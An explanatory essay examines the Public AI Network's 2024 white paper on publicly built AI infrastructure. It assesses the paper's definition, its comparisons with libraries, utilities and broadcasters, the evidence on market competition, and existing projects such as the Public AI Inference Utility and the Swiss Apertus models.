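# The Public AI Network's white paper "Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good"

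## What is the white paper, and what does it mean by "public AI"?

In August 2024 the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and policy advocates, released a white paper called *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. The network argues that societies should build AI systems themselves, as earlier generations built railways, power grids and public broadcasters, instead of only buying or regulating what companies make. It wants public money to go into computing power, data, models and complete services. It defines public AI as AI with the common good as its central goal and three features: public access, public accountability and permanent public goods.

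Eight people wrote the paper: Brandon Jackson and Joshua Tan of Metagov, a research group on digital governance; B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman of the Aspen Institute; Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group in Washington; SJ Klein of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center; Alex Krasodomski of the London think tank Chatham House; and Flynn Devine of Boundary Object Studio. They say it does not represent the views of their institutions. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), the work began in the summer of 2023, when Tan, Garcia and Klein started talking at a camp for decentralized-web enthusiasts in a California redwood forest.

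The white paper launched on 14 August 2024 at "Towards a More Public AI", an invitation-only event with 79 guests at the Library of Congress. Its preferred citation is dated 10 August, and its deposit record, *Public AI* (2024), is dated 8 August. These earlier dates are consistent with the keynote published by Aspen Digital, in which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig mentioned that guests had received the document before they came. In October 2024 the network issued a revision with a better design and one substantive change, renaming the third feature from "Permanently Public" to "Permanent Public Goods". The new name uses "public goods", a technical term from economics that does not fit very well.

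A few other terms recur throughout. The AI stack is the set of layers behind an AI service, chiefly computing power (called "compute"), data, models and applications. Training a model sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, which takes compute every time. An open-weight model has weights that people can download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind them. A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones rather than replacing them.

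### Where the phrase came from

The Public AI Network believes that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders coined "public AI" in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a June 2023 essay for *Foreign Policy*. Schneier and Sanders (2023) use the term only in passing. They propose a public option, a program that the US government would fund and direct, with the expertise housed in federal agencies, to develop models that anyone could reuse. They estimate that the computing for a single training run costs upward of $100 million, and argue that a government can afford this as well as a company can and would not need to own chip factories or cloud data centers. They reject two cheaper alternatives because licensing models from technology companies would give the public no control over training, and nonprofit models depend on donors and leaders who can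 change their minds.

This credit is slightly off, because Schneier, Farrell and Sanders had already written of "public A.I. systems" two months earlier in a *Slate* article, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (2023), which the white paper cites in a footnote on another point. The article explains the public option through health care, where a public plan widens access and puts pressure on the prices and features of private plans. A follow-up, *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), likewise assumes that federally funded models would leave room for private ones.

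In November 2023, *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), which Tan wrote with three others, gave an academic definition of public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It named as a forerunner a 2019 *New York Times* opinion piece in which Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman called for a public research consortium. Vincent, Bau and colleagues imagined several institutional forms, including a national AI agency similar to a national health service and a set of library-like organizations offering many models. They also observed that the same model, with the same weights, can be public, private or open source, depending on the arrangement around it.

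The white paper defines public AI more broadly. Its definition covers datasets, computing centers and standards as well as models, and no longer requires a public body to be in charge. The Public AI Network writes in a footnote that states have a leading role, but developers and citizens must do their part. Philanthropic money and public-private partnerships are acceptable if the funders cannot use them to take control. So a cooperative that answers to a citizens' assembly could qualify, and a ministry that ignored its citizens could fail to. This flexibility makes the test harder to apply, because deciding whether "the public" controls a laboratory takes more judgment than looking up who owns it.

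### The three features

Under each feature the authors set three criteria, given here in paraphrase.

| Feature | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Public access | Bring essential capabilities to more people; level the field between large and small players; cost users nothing, or only what the service costs to provide |
| Public accountability | Put public benefit first; stay in line with public goals and values; leave ultimate control with the public |
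| Permanent public goods | Have lasting funding and upkeep; reward shared effort; keep private interests from taking it over |

Public access means that some capabilities are so important for taking part in public life that everyone should have them. The Public AI Network mentions education, tools for basic economic life and whatever people need to solve local problems, but leaves the choice to each society. Publishing code is not enough, because a person may still lack the money, the hardware or a model that works in their language. Small firms and universities should also be able to get the compute and data they need to build AI, and ordinary people should get breakthroughs that a private seller would price as luxuries, such as medical or legal advice.

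The executive summary promises "affordable" access, but the criterion allows a provider to charge at cost, and for an expensive model that may still be more than poor users can afford. The white paper lists subsidies for disadvantaged groups among the possible pricing tools, but its definition of public AI doesn't require them.

The Public AI Network observes that few technologists oppose the common good, but very few firms change course when the public disapproves of a decision. Public accountability therefore requires more than consultation. The public needs ultimate control, meaning a mechanism that makes developers change direction. A public regulator might provide this, or public institutions might develop AI themselves. The white paper also points to data trusts, cooperatives and citizens' assemblies, and to individual rights such as contesting an automated decision or opting out of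 an AI service. Control includes the power to refuse, so a public developer might leave out a feature because it would help disinformation campaigns, or decline to pass user data to advertisers.

The white paper calls for permanence because some online services offered free access and later withdrew it to satisfy investors. People will not build their lives or businesses on a system that somebody can withdraw, so its funding and governance must rule that out. The white paper describes public ownership as the simple solution in the past, and allows for others where it is not feasible. The criterion about rewarding shared effort gets the least explanation. The closest thing to one is a passage on public datasets, which proposes that use of the common resource should bring in revenue for its upkeep, so that users do not simply free-ride on it.

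The Public AI Network uses a new label because it finds the existing ones inadequate. It thinks "responsible AI", "open source AI" and "democratic AI" are worthwhile ambitions, but that they leave too much of the development process unspecified and that companies have begun to co-opt the terms. A firm can publish principles of responsible AI and still make every decision in-house, or call a product democratic because many people use it. The Network expects private providers to adopt the language of public AI too while trying to stay gatekeepers, so it insists on all three features together.

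The argument about open source is the strongest of these, and later work has developed it. An open source license settles what people may do with a model after its release, but not who pays to run it or who decides what the next version will be like. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, call downloaded weights "inert" for anyone without the compute and engineers to use them. Even among those who can use them, the user feedback developers need to improve the model stays scattered across separate operators. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (June 2026), makes the same distinction between an open license and real availability. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, noted that no AI system had yet been formally recognized as a digital public good, a certification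 for open technology that serves development goals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because part of the reason may be that the certifiers are still adapting their standard to AI.

The white paper criticizes other labels for leaving the decisive points unspecified, but the same criticism applies to some extent to its own term "ultimate control." It doesn't specify how many people must be able to overrule the developer, through which body, or on which decisions. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same laboratory.

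### Two hard cases: Llama and Falcon

Meta's Llama is a good first test because people so often describe it as open. It meets only part of the access criterion. Meta let outsiders download the weights, and someone with suitable hardware can run a small version without paying anybody, but large versions need expensive servers. In the keynote that Aspen Digital published, Lessig also cited a clause in the license against using Llama or its outputs to improve other language models, and said a license with such a clause is not open source. The white paper cites a report that Meta would withhold a version of Llama from the European Union, which is hard to reconcile with universal availability.

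Llama fails on accountability because Meta makes the decisions and no public mechanism can reverse them. It also falls short on permanence, which concerns funding and upkeep. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta can revoke the license, and they cite reports that Llama 4 will be the last of the family as the company turns to closed models. A business that relies on Llama could therefore lose its license and have no successor model to move to. Copies already on thousands of machines will keep working, and may outlast a hosted public service whose budget a finance ministry can cut, but that does little to secure the model's funding and upkeep. The white paper's diagram of the field puts Llama among private models, next to ChatGPT and Claude.

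Suppose a national laboratory hosted Llama for everyone, free of charge and under parliamentary oversight. Vincent and colleagues would probably count the service as public AI, because they say some forms of public AI may use privately developed models. The white paper's definition seems to exclude it, because accountability must cover every key decision from planning onwards, and Meta had already made the decisions about training. This strictness is a drawback, since hosting somebody else's model is likely the cheapest way for a small country to begin.

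Falcon is a more awkward example because it comes from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The diagram lists it as a public model beside Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Singapore's SEA-LION, and the Public AI Network does not explain why. The obvious explanation is state backing, which is not one of the nine criteria. The Network suggests oversight by a regulator or by public institutions for countries with "healthy democracies", but it does not say what would replace that oversight elsewhere, or how citizens of the Emirates could exercise ultimate control over Falcon.

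The white paper introduces the diagram's entries as examples of public AI projects already in progress, so it is hard to read the diagram as a rough map on which "public" only means "not a company's". The white paper doesn't score any of the entries against its criteria, and Falcon may not be the only one that would struggle to meet them. Its definition of public AI is stricter than that of Vincent and colleagues, yet it still includes Falcon. Vincent and colleagues had at least addressed the problem. They wrote that the kind of democratic input a public system gets depends on how its jurisdiction is governed, which in effect admits that public AI under an unaccountable government will be unaccountable too.

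### A minimum test and a banner

The Public AI Network presents its definition as a "minimum viable set of requirements" that can guarantee that infrastructure serves the public interest, which implies a test that systems pass or fail. In a footnote a few pages earlier, however, the network uses the word "public" to unite a coalition and hopes it can be "vague but exciting", a comment written on Tim Berners-Lee's first proposal for the World Wide Web by his manager at the physics laboratory CERN. The conclusion describes public AI more loosely, as "an approach, a vision, an ethos".

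These aims are compatible up to a point, since a movement can have a loose name and strict entry rules. But the rules themselves use the loose word "public", requiring that the public have ultimate control and that systems match public goals and values. A model trained by a Swiss institute and used in forty countries has several publics, which may want different things from it. The footnote refers to "many publics" but doesn't specify which one decides. Falcon's place in the diagram seems to reflect the coalition-building sense of "public" rather than the test.

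The criteria have also changed since the white paper. Tan and colleagues list four principles in their 2026 paper: public support, public access, public accountability, and commitments by private companies. Permanent public goods is no longer a separate principle, although Tan helped write the white paper that made it essential. Some of its content is now under public support, which calls for public funding of inference and deployment. Other groups, including the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), have offered their own definitions.

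### Public goods in the economist's sense

The feature that disappeared is also the one with the technical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that in economics a public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep people from using it. National defense is the standard example. A grain of rice has neither property and is a private good. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rivalrous but excludable, which makes it a club good. The classification has little to do with whether a government or a company provides the good.

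Some layers of the AI stack fit the definition better than others. A file of model weights is close to a public good, because one person's copy leaves no less for others and, after an unrestricted release, it is hard to keep anyone from using it. The same is largely true of an open dataset. A hosted model is rivalrous once demand approaches capacity, because each request occupies processors that other users are waiting for. It is always excludable, because the operator can require an account or payment. The access criterion even builds in exclusion, since a service that charges at cost turns away people who do not pay.

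Tan and colleagues concede most of this in a footnote, where they class frontier models as "impure public goods" or club goods because the models are useless without private complements such as compute and energy. Their first example is a lighthouse that ships pay for through light dues. For AI they prefer the example of a library whose books are free for everyone but whose catalog has grown so vast that ordinary readers can't find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but readers now pay for access to their contents, and how democratic that access is depends on who collects the fee.

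As a point about terminology, this is a minor problem for the white paper. Roads and other classic infrastructure often fail the economist's test too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes their reputation as public goods to the benefits they spread to people who never paid for them. The encyclopedia also reports a suggestion that public provision can itself make a good public, because once a government provides something, private companies have no reason to develop ways of excluding people who don't pay. It also describes a definition by the philosopher Angela Kallhoff that suits the white paper better. Under her definition, a good is public if everyone who benefits has access to the same amount and kind of benefit, and if no rule limits it to chosen beneficiaries. A free hosted model could meet both conditions until it became congested.

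A more generous definition doesn't solve the problem of congestion. Most of the cost of a dataset is in making it, and each additional reader adds almost nothing. A hosted model costs more to run with each additional user, so a free public service becomes more expensive as more people use it. A government that wants to keep the service open to everyone has to pay the rising cost, charge for use, or ration access with queues and limits.

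## Why does the paper compare AI to libraries, highways and utilities, and do the comparisons hold?

Behind the Public AI Network's comparisons with railways, post offices and the BBC is an argument about markets, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming infrastructure. It will probably enter nearly every transaction and workplace, so much other activity will depend on it.
2. Large models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. A developer has to pay for compute, data, compliance and specialized staff before the first customer arrives, and a firm with more users collects more feedback for improving its models.
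3. Once private platforms have locked their users in, they raise prices or cut corners on quality.
4. Regulation lets a society press the brakes but not steer.
5. So the public should build its own options, which would guarantee a dependable price and quality whatever the private providers did.

Few people would dispute that AI is becoming infrastructure. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), a newsletter essay that the Forum reprinted as the writer's own view, treats it as infrastructure already. But people can depend on something without the state having to provide it. The writer, who is sympathetic to public AI, imagines a government supermarket chain selling healthy food at cost, and grants that the idea sounds crazy. Most countries leave food to private shops, because the shops compete. The case for public options in an existing market therefore rests mainly on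 monopoly and lock-in. (The Network has a separate case for building things that no company wants to sell, and that one works even in a competitive market.)

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In October 2024, Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, disputed claims of weak competition in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood was responding to a different paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI* from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and asked why so many people in AI were working 60 hours a week or more if there was so little competition. This is a weak argument, because companies racing to become the monopolist would work just as hard, but there is now better evidence of competition.

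Several companies sell models at or near the frontier, and some customers move between them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, Google received the most requests for 51 weeks until the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook it in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also says that competition for customers has spread beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

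Open-weight models have stayed close behind proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on the same index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has gone up and down since 2024, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If scale and user feedback compounded as the Network expected, proprietary models should have been pulling further ahead, but by this measure they haven't.

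The measure has limits. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap is also wider for some skills, including cybersecurity, where Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Prices have fallen too. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. But the Network expects firms to spend heavily and offer cheap services in the early years, then recover the money once they have a captive market, so a price war can't refute its theory.

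The capability gap is harder to dismiss, but open-weight competition also depends on companies accepting little income from their open models. Mozilla reported that open models handled roughly a third of real-world use but earned 4% of the revenue. Most of the strongest open models come from well-funded companies. Tan and colleagues counted six million monthly downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B in January 2026, compared with 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, which comes from a nonprofit.

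So AI in 2026 looks like an oligopoly with cheap competitors close behind, and those competitors may not last. This is a weaker premise than natural monopoly, and it supports a weaker conclusion. The public may need protection in case the cheap competitors disappear, but it doesn't necessarily need a full public rival to the leading companies.

### Lock-in and withdrawn access

Tan and colleagues argue that free access to AI doesn't show that the market is working, because people can have access without control. A company can offer a free chatbot, they say, while hiding how it works, and can withdraw it at any time. They cite Meta's reported abandonment of open Llama models and Alibaba's decision to end the free version of Qwen Code, a coding tool.

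Both examples look weaker at the end of 2026. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta released a new open-weight model in August and said more would follow. In October, Meta published the weights of a much larger model under "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Competition may have helped, since Mark Zuckerberg was calling for the US to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. But Meta made each of these decisions alone and could reverse course again.

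Alibaba ended Qwen Code's free tier on 15 April 2026, according to the tool's *Authentication* page. The page directs users to Alibaba's paid plan or to outside services, and the tool also works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users lost a subsidy but could keep the tool and switch providers, which is close to the opposite of lock-in.

Alibaba's treatment of its models supports the Network's argument better. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company has closed the weights of several top models while still releasing less capable ones, apparently because it now cares more about revenue than reach. DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026, about two weeks after it took the lead on OpenRouter. Mozilla lists this as the first price rise for an open model. The Network warned about this order of events, but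 other companies can host DeepSeek's published weights, which limits how much DeepSeek can charge.

OpenAI's paying customers, who can leave, evidently have some influence over the company but not control of it. OpenAI planned to cut usage limits for subscribers to its $200 plan but doubled them after complaints, McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. But it has also tested a shared allowance that could make heavy users run out sooner, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*.

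Tan and colleagues' clearest example of lock-in is coding agents, AI programs that write and test software. A company's subscription is cheap if developers work in the company's own tool, but using the same model in an open tool means paying by use, which costs several times more. Open-source developers therefore have a strong reason to use the proprietary tools, where the company can collect their corrections and preferences as training data. This is the feedback advantage in the Network's argument, though it has not yet produced a runaway lead.

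In June 2026 the United States suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, the most abrupt withdrawal of the year. It lifted the controls within weeks. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) presents this as a warning to Europe about depending on decisions made elsewhere. The suspension is a good reason for a country to keep an alternative at home, but it also weakens the case for trusting governments in general to keep AI available. If one state ran a public system, its foreign users could still lose access through that state's decisions.

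### Regulating companies or building alternatives

The Network doubts that regulation can keep up with such a fast-moving technology. It notes that companies sometimes leave a market rather than comply, and that regulators know less than the firms they oversee. Tan and colleagues call regulation essential, but say it "does little to guarantee access, usability, or equitable participation".

This understates what regulation can do, since it can order companies to do things as well as forbid them. The white paper itself cites the universal service policy of the US Federal Communications Commission, under which private phone companies help pay to connect places that are expensive to serve. The Vanderbilt paper combines public AI with utility-style rules, such as requiring infrastructure providers to serve all customers on equal terms. A rule that lets people take their data to another provider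 would also address lock-in more directly than a new public model would. The Network wants standards for this kind of switching too, but as something for governments to invest in.

Building public AI has an advantage over regulation where no company wants to make a product, or to make it well. Tan and colleagues give the example of GPT-SW3, which Swedish developers trained because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish. Lockwood raises the concern that American rules might push AI development to countries without them, but a public developer has no reason to leave.

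But a public model can't stop a private one from causing harm, because people can still use the private one. A government that wants wide access and protection from harm will need to build public models and regulate AI, as Tan and colleagues accept. The Network's contrast between braking and steering makes building and regulating look more like alternatives than they are.

### What the older services are meant to teach

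The white paper uses the post office and the library as examples of universal access. In 1851 the US government began charging a flat rate for letters across the continent, and the Network credits this with a flourishing of national culture. Jackson (2024), one of the white paper's authors, adds in *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* that the policy was expensive but connected rural communities. Jackson also reports that usage grew 45-fold in 1851, which is hard to believe for a single year. The principle doesn't depend on that figure, because under a flat rate the customers who are cheap to serve help pay for those who aren't.

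With AI, people may be expensive to serve because of their language rather than their location. Answering a request from a remote village costs about the same as answering one from a city if both have a connection, but collecting enough text in the village's language may cost a great deal. Libraries are a closer match here, since Jackson values them for placing staff in every community to meet local linguistic and cultural needs. The comparison fits public datasets particularly well, and the Network also makes it.

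England's National Health Service is the model for a service that is free at the point of use. Jackson gives part of the credit to NICE, the body that identifies treatments offering good value for money, which the health service can then provide to everyone. A free service with a limited budget needs somebody to decide what it will cover, so a free AI service would need its own version of NICE.

The Network uses the BBC to show that a public body with a charter can pursue a mission other than profit and set its own course. Jackson also likes its license fee, which gave the early BBC a reason to get more people to buy radios. The comparison fits poorly with the demand that the public have ultimate control, because people value a public broadcaster partly for its freedom from whoever is in power. The Network acknowledges the need to balance autonomy against binding oversight, but the BBC's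 example doesn't show how a government could do that for a model that millions of people use.

The white paper uses railway tracks and power plants to illustrate shared layers. If the public owns the tracks, competing companies can run trains on them, and the Network wants public compute, data and standards to work similarly. Lockwood objects to the Vanderbilt paper's related comparison of AI to the old coal and railroad companies, because coal and railroads are each useful separately, while a data center is useless without chips and the chips are useless without a model to run. This dependence seems to help the case for shared layers, because the more one layer depends on another, the more power the owner of a scarce layer has.

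The white paper uses Britain's privatized water companies as a warning. It says they took profits out of money meant for repairs and left record levels of waste in British rivers. The comparison exaggerates how trapped AI users are, because most people can change their chatbot but an English household can't change its water company. It works better as evidence about regulation. The World Economic Forum essay treats water as relatively easy to regulate because contamination is easy to identify. English water companies had regulators throughout, and if regulation fell short there, AI will probably be harder to regulate well.

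### Where AI differs from a road or a water main

Governments have usually built infrastructure to fill gaps that private companies left. The World Economic Forum essay objects that public AI would be more like laying a second railroad network beside the first than like subsidizing branch lines to remote places. Private AI is already available almost everywhere, often for free, so there is no such gap to fill.

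This seriously weakens the comparisons with highways and railways. It weakens the post office comparison less, because the post office carries parcels alongside FedEx and DHL and keeps an affordable service running if they raise prices or stop serving an area. The BBC comparison falls in between. The BBC had a monopoly on British broadcasting for decades, so American public television, which developed alongside large commercial networks and stayed much smaller than them, is a closer precedent for what the Network proposes.

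The best reply to the objection is that a public service needn't build every model itself. It could host existing open-weight models and spend its development money on more specialized needs, such as neglected languages and scientific uses. But under a strict reading of the Network's own definition, a company's model would not be public AI even if a public service hosted it.

Another of Lockwood's objections, aimed at the Vanderbilt paper but relevant here, is that utilities are "geographically anchored" to their customers, while AI companies compete worldwide. Water is a natural monopoly because a second set of pipes would waste money, but a household in Leeds can use a model that runs in Virginia or Hangzhou. Global supply therefore weakens the argument from monopoly, but it strengthens the argument from dependence, because a foreign government can interrupt the supply. A country without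 leading AI companies of its own has good reason to keep some capacity at home, while an American public option needs a different justification.

AI models also become outdated much faster than roads, which last for decades with repairs. A government that had matched the best model in June 2026 would have owned an outdated one by December. On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first proprietary model to reach 323, in June. Fable 5.1 reached 337 in September, and by December Fable 5.2 led with 368.

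An outdated model can still be useful. Mozilla estimates that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, so a public service could run some months behind the leading models and still satisfy most of its users. The institution can also outlast any particular model, just as a library keeps buying books and a broadcaster keeps making programs. Datasets, standards and experienced staff would carry over from one model to the next.

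That reply works for the comparisons with the library and the BBC, but not for the one with the highway. A government that thinks of AI as a highway will budget for one large payment and modest upkeep, but an AI service needs funding closer to the BBC's annual income because it has to keep replacing its models.

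## What does the paper propose to build, and how much of it exists?

The Public AI Network proposes three types of public investment. Horizontal platforms are public options for single layers of the AI stack, such as compute or data. Vertical platforms are complete services, run like utilities, that people can use directly. New public goods are tools for problems that markets neglect, such as a medical adviser open to everyone. The Network's 2024 diagram of private and public examples has "None, Yet" in four of the public boxes.

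| Part of the diagram | Private examples | Public examples in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | AWS, Azure | NAIRR, Empire AI |
| Expert datasets | Scale AI | None, yet |
| Foundation models | ChatGPT, Llama, Claude | GPT-SW3, Falcon, SEA-LION |
| Marketplaces for applications | OpenAI's GPTs, Salesforce | None, yet |
| Auditing | Not disclosed | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Complete AI services | OpenAI, Anthropic | None, yet |
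| AI doctor | No entry | None, yet |

### Public options for each layer

Horizontal platforms are meant to stop large companies from using their control of one layer to dominate the others. A cloud company that also sells its own models has less power over a startup if the startup can get compute from a public center. The Network cites as its precedent the internet's TCP/IP standards, which divided the system into layers that different organizations could build separately. The Network would begin with the most expensive components, since those keep the most people out.

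The Network worries about a "compute divide" that keeps universities out of basic AI research. In 2024 it pointed to a Canadian program and three American projects, which mostly provide compute. NAIRR, the National AI Research Resource, was then a two-year pilot that gave researchers computing time, datasets and models from the government and private contributors. Empire AI in New York and CalCompute in California were also meant to support local economic development. These projects mainly help people who build or study AI, so a voter who only wants a good chatbot would get little from them directly.

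In the short term, the Network wants governments to build on existing public repositories to create open versions of the curated datasets that companies keep to themselves. In the long term, data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from, would set terms for its use and bring in revenue. The Network expects fields such as health care to share far more data if the public could control how it was used afterwards. But the two plans partly conflict, because a trust can't charge for a dataset that is already free to download, so governments would have to decide early which data to give away and which to hold back.

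Public models are for developers who don't want their products to depend on a private company's components, and for places and languages that companies serve badly. Shared standards would help customers switch providers. The Network wants funding alongside the standards so that open-source developers rely less on the dominant companies.

### Complete services and neglected problems

The Public AI Network argues for vertical platforms using the example of Apple, which controls both the iPhone and its App Store and has used that position to take 30% of sales. A company that controls a whole AI service could do the same. A public utility would give customers an alternative, competing on price, trustworthiness and values as well as features. The Network accepts that starting one may cost as much as starting a traditional utility, but expects public compute and data to reduce the cost and sales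 to help pay for upkeep.

"Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good" proposes new public goods for cases where companies see no profit, fear legal trouble or can't coordinate. An AI doctor is the best example because all three apply. Hospitals and clinics hold the data such a system would need, but they hesitate to share it. A public project with an obvious medical purpose might bring them together, then offer the system to people who rarely see a doctor. The other suggestions are a tutor, a very local weather forecaster and scientific models such as AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory.

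The Network adds that specialized projects can grow into general infrastructure, as ARPANET and CERN's hypertext system did. Both were exceptionally successful, so they are weak evidence for what a typical project will do. The coordination argument is better, but the legal risk that deters companies from offering medical advice would still exist under public ownership. The Network doesn't explain who would be liable when the AI doctor was wrong.

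### Who would pay

States would cover most of the up-front costs because they can make large fixed investments. Philanthropists and companies could also contribute, under safeguards. The Network suggests new kinds of corporation in which representative assemblies, rather than shareholders, make the decisions. For running costs, it suggests fees that cover the cost of the service, public subsidies, lower prices for disadvantaged groups, and different prices for more and less capable versions.

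Sweden's GPT-SW3 shows why running costs need their own plan. Citing a seminar by Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, the Network says that public model builders without public compute can't host a model for everyone, so they have to publish the weights to make it accessible. Other companies then host the model and keep the revenue, while the builders go on looking for grants.

Public hosting solves only part of this. If the weights stay open, a private host can still offer the same model without paying the people who made it. A public host would have to be cheaper or more trusted, and would also have to send some of its income to the model's builders. The alternative is permanent grants, which is how most public research is funded.

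At-cost fees will also make a public service more expensive than its private rivals while those rivals give access away. The service will therefore need a subsidy when private competition is strongest.

### The Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility, launched on 2 September 2025, is the most direct attempt to fill the diagram's empty box for a complete service. Joshua Tan, one of the white paper's authors, founded Public AI, the nonprofit behind it. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the service runs models from public institutions on computers that governments and companies donate, and spreads requests among those computers. It doesn't train models. Anyone can use the chat website, and developers can connect their own software.

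Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues report in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that the service had thousands of active users a day by June 2026. They work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, so they have an interest in the project looking successful, but even their figure is very small for a service meant to be a public access point for several countries.

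According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the nonprofit planned to run 24 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Amazon's Zurich data center for the first three months after launch, using about $124,000 of computing credits. It aimed to serve about 2,500 people at once. The credits lasted much longer than expected, partly because engineers grouped requests efficiently. Intel later backed the use of ordinary processors for the smaller models, which can run without GPUs. These machines have also hosted the European model EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA.

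The Utility does well on the white paper's test of access, since it is free. It is harder to see how the public controls the Utility. The nonprofit says that its funding, choice of models and operating principles are open, and it invites communities to decide on the standing instructions for their national version, but publishing decisions doesn't give outsiders the power to reverse them. The Utility is weakest on permanence, because in 2025 the nonprofit relied on donated GPU time and advertising subsidies to keep access free, and only hoped for long-term state funding.

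The Utility also depends partly on the industry that the Network wants an alternative to. Public AI lists Amazon and Intel among its partners, alongside public computing centers in Germany and Australia. The Utility can move an open model to another host, and already sends some of its traffic to Austria and Germany, so this dependence is milder than it looks, though somebody would still have to pay for the replacement machines.

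There is now a second public service, an inference service that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) announced in July 2026 for its users and the Swiss academic community. A public institution backs it, so it will probably last longer than the Utility, but most Swiss residents can't use it.

Progress on the other three empty boxes is patchier. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models has published the examples it used to teach them to answer questions, along with pairs of better and worse answers (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). These serve a similar purpose to the private expert datasets in the diagram, but the team used AI models to judge answers, whereas expert datasets are meant to include contributions from people with specialist knowledge.

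The Utility launched with a few plugins, including one for Swiss German, which is far from a public marketplace for applications. In June 2026, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL presented MeditronFO, an open framework for building clinical models. It might provide parts for an AI doctor, but patients can't consult it.

### How good are the public models?

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (also called weights). They also published the data and code. Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 and also accepts images and audio. Xu and colleagues compared the Apertus models with others at the stage before the final training that turns a model into an assistant. The scores below are percentages. MMLU-Pro is a difficult test of knowledge across many subjects, and the other two columns are averages over several tests.

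| Model | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 43.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 48.0 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.0 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus and is far ahead of it on everything except languages. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore suggested that one reason is that fully open developers have to leave out some useful data. The Swiss team does exclude restrictively licensed material, and when websites ask not to be used, it leaves out even older copies of them. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3, a fully open model from an American nonprofit, beats Apertus on knowledge and reasoning despite being much smaller. The Swiss team's work on languages does seem to have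 helped, since Apertus is well ahead of OLMo there and close to Qwen.

The uses of Apertus fit this pattern. The canton of Ticino runs it in-house to translate sensitive government documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. These users care about languages, privacy or knowing how the model works, and can manage without the strongest reasoning.

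Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a chatbot that answers questions about the city, but by September 2026 it still hadn't used the model in client projects. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, the new version scored 59% on one quality measure, up from 40% for the old one. The OpenAI system running alongside it rose from 70% to 87% after switching to GPT-5.6 Luna, so the gap between them barely narrowed.

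AI Singapore builds SEA-LION by adapting existing models to Southeast Asian languages, a different approach from that of Apertus. It built one version on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. This is the kind of reuse the white paper is meant to encourage, since one public project saved another the cost of starting from nothing. It also suggests that not every country needs to train its own foundation model.

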